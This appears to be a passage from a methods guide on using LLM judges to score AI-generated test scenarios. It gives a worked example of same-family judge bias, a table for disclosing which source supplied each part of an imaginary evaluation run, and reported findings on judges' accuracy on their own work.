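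The better choice depends on what the team wants from the scores. Suppose generators A and B each write scenarios that catch 100 of 200 faults. Judge A belongs to generator A's family, and the outside judge is unrelated to both. Both judges recognise all the real catches, but they also credit some faults that the scenarios missed:

| Judge | A's misses wrongly credited | B's misses wrongly credited | Score for A | Score for B |
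|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 60% | 54% |
| Outside judge | 35 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 67.5% | 66.5% |

Judge A is better for finding gaps in A's scenarios, because it identifies 80 of the 100 missed faults and the outside judge identifies only 65. But the outside judge is better for comparing the generators, because its scores for the two equally good sets differ by only 1 point, while judge A scores the set from the generator related to it 6 points higher.

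A team can produce this table from a sample with right answers supplied by experts or test runs. The team needs to count errors separately for each generator, since one overall accuracy figure would hide the pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly points out that a single figure for agreement with people hides the individual biases of judges of chatbot answers.

The team should use the outside judge if it is about as accurate as the related one. If the outside judge is clearly worse, the related judge can still look for gaps, with a person checking a sample of the items it passes. The related judge shouldn't decide which generator is best, and no judge should give the final score to scenarios that the generator revised using that judge's verdicts.

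### What to disclose

Readers can spot circular grading only if they know who supplied each part. A short table is enough. This one is for an imaginary run of the reset rubric:

| Part | Source | Link to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Model A | The generator itself |
| Obligations | Product owner and tester | None |
| Faults | Four from developers, two from Model B | Different developer |
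| Reference answers | None used | None |
| Validation labels | 60 from two experts, 40 from Model B | Different developer |
| Judge | Model C | Different developer, training data unknown |
| Revisions | Three rounds using Model C's verdicts | Generator saw the judge's reasons |
| Final check | Two experts, 50 scenarios | None |

"Unknown" is a valid entry, and for training data it will often be the only accurate one. A table like this would have made it obvious that Huang and colleagues' study used only OpenAI models. It also shows a weakness in the imaginary run, because Model B supplied both some of the faults and some of the labels used to check the judge.

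The team should report the scores from before and after the revisions, and give the judge's agreement with human labels and with model labels separately. If the team tried other judges, it should include their results too, especially when the judges disagree.

*PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, tests three models that had also helped to build it, and marks them in its results. It compares each one's accuracy on its own work with its accuracy on other models' work. The differences were +9.1, −0.6 and −15.7 percentage points, so the models weren't consistently more accurate on their own work. Two of the three had also filtered the benchmark's data, and the paper acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of that filtering.
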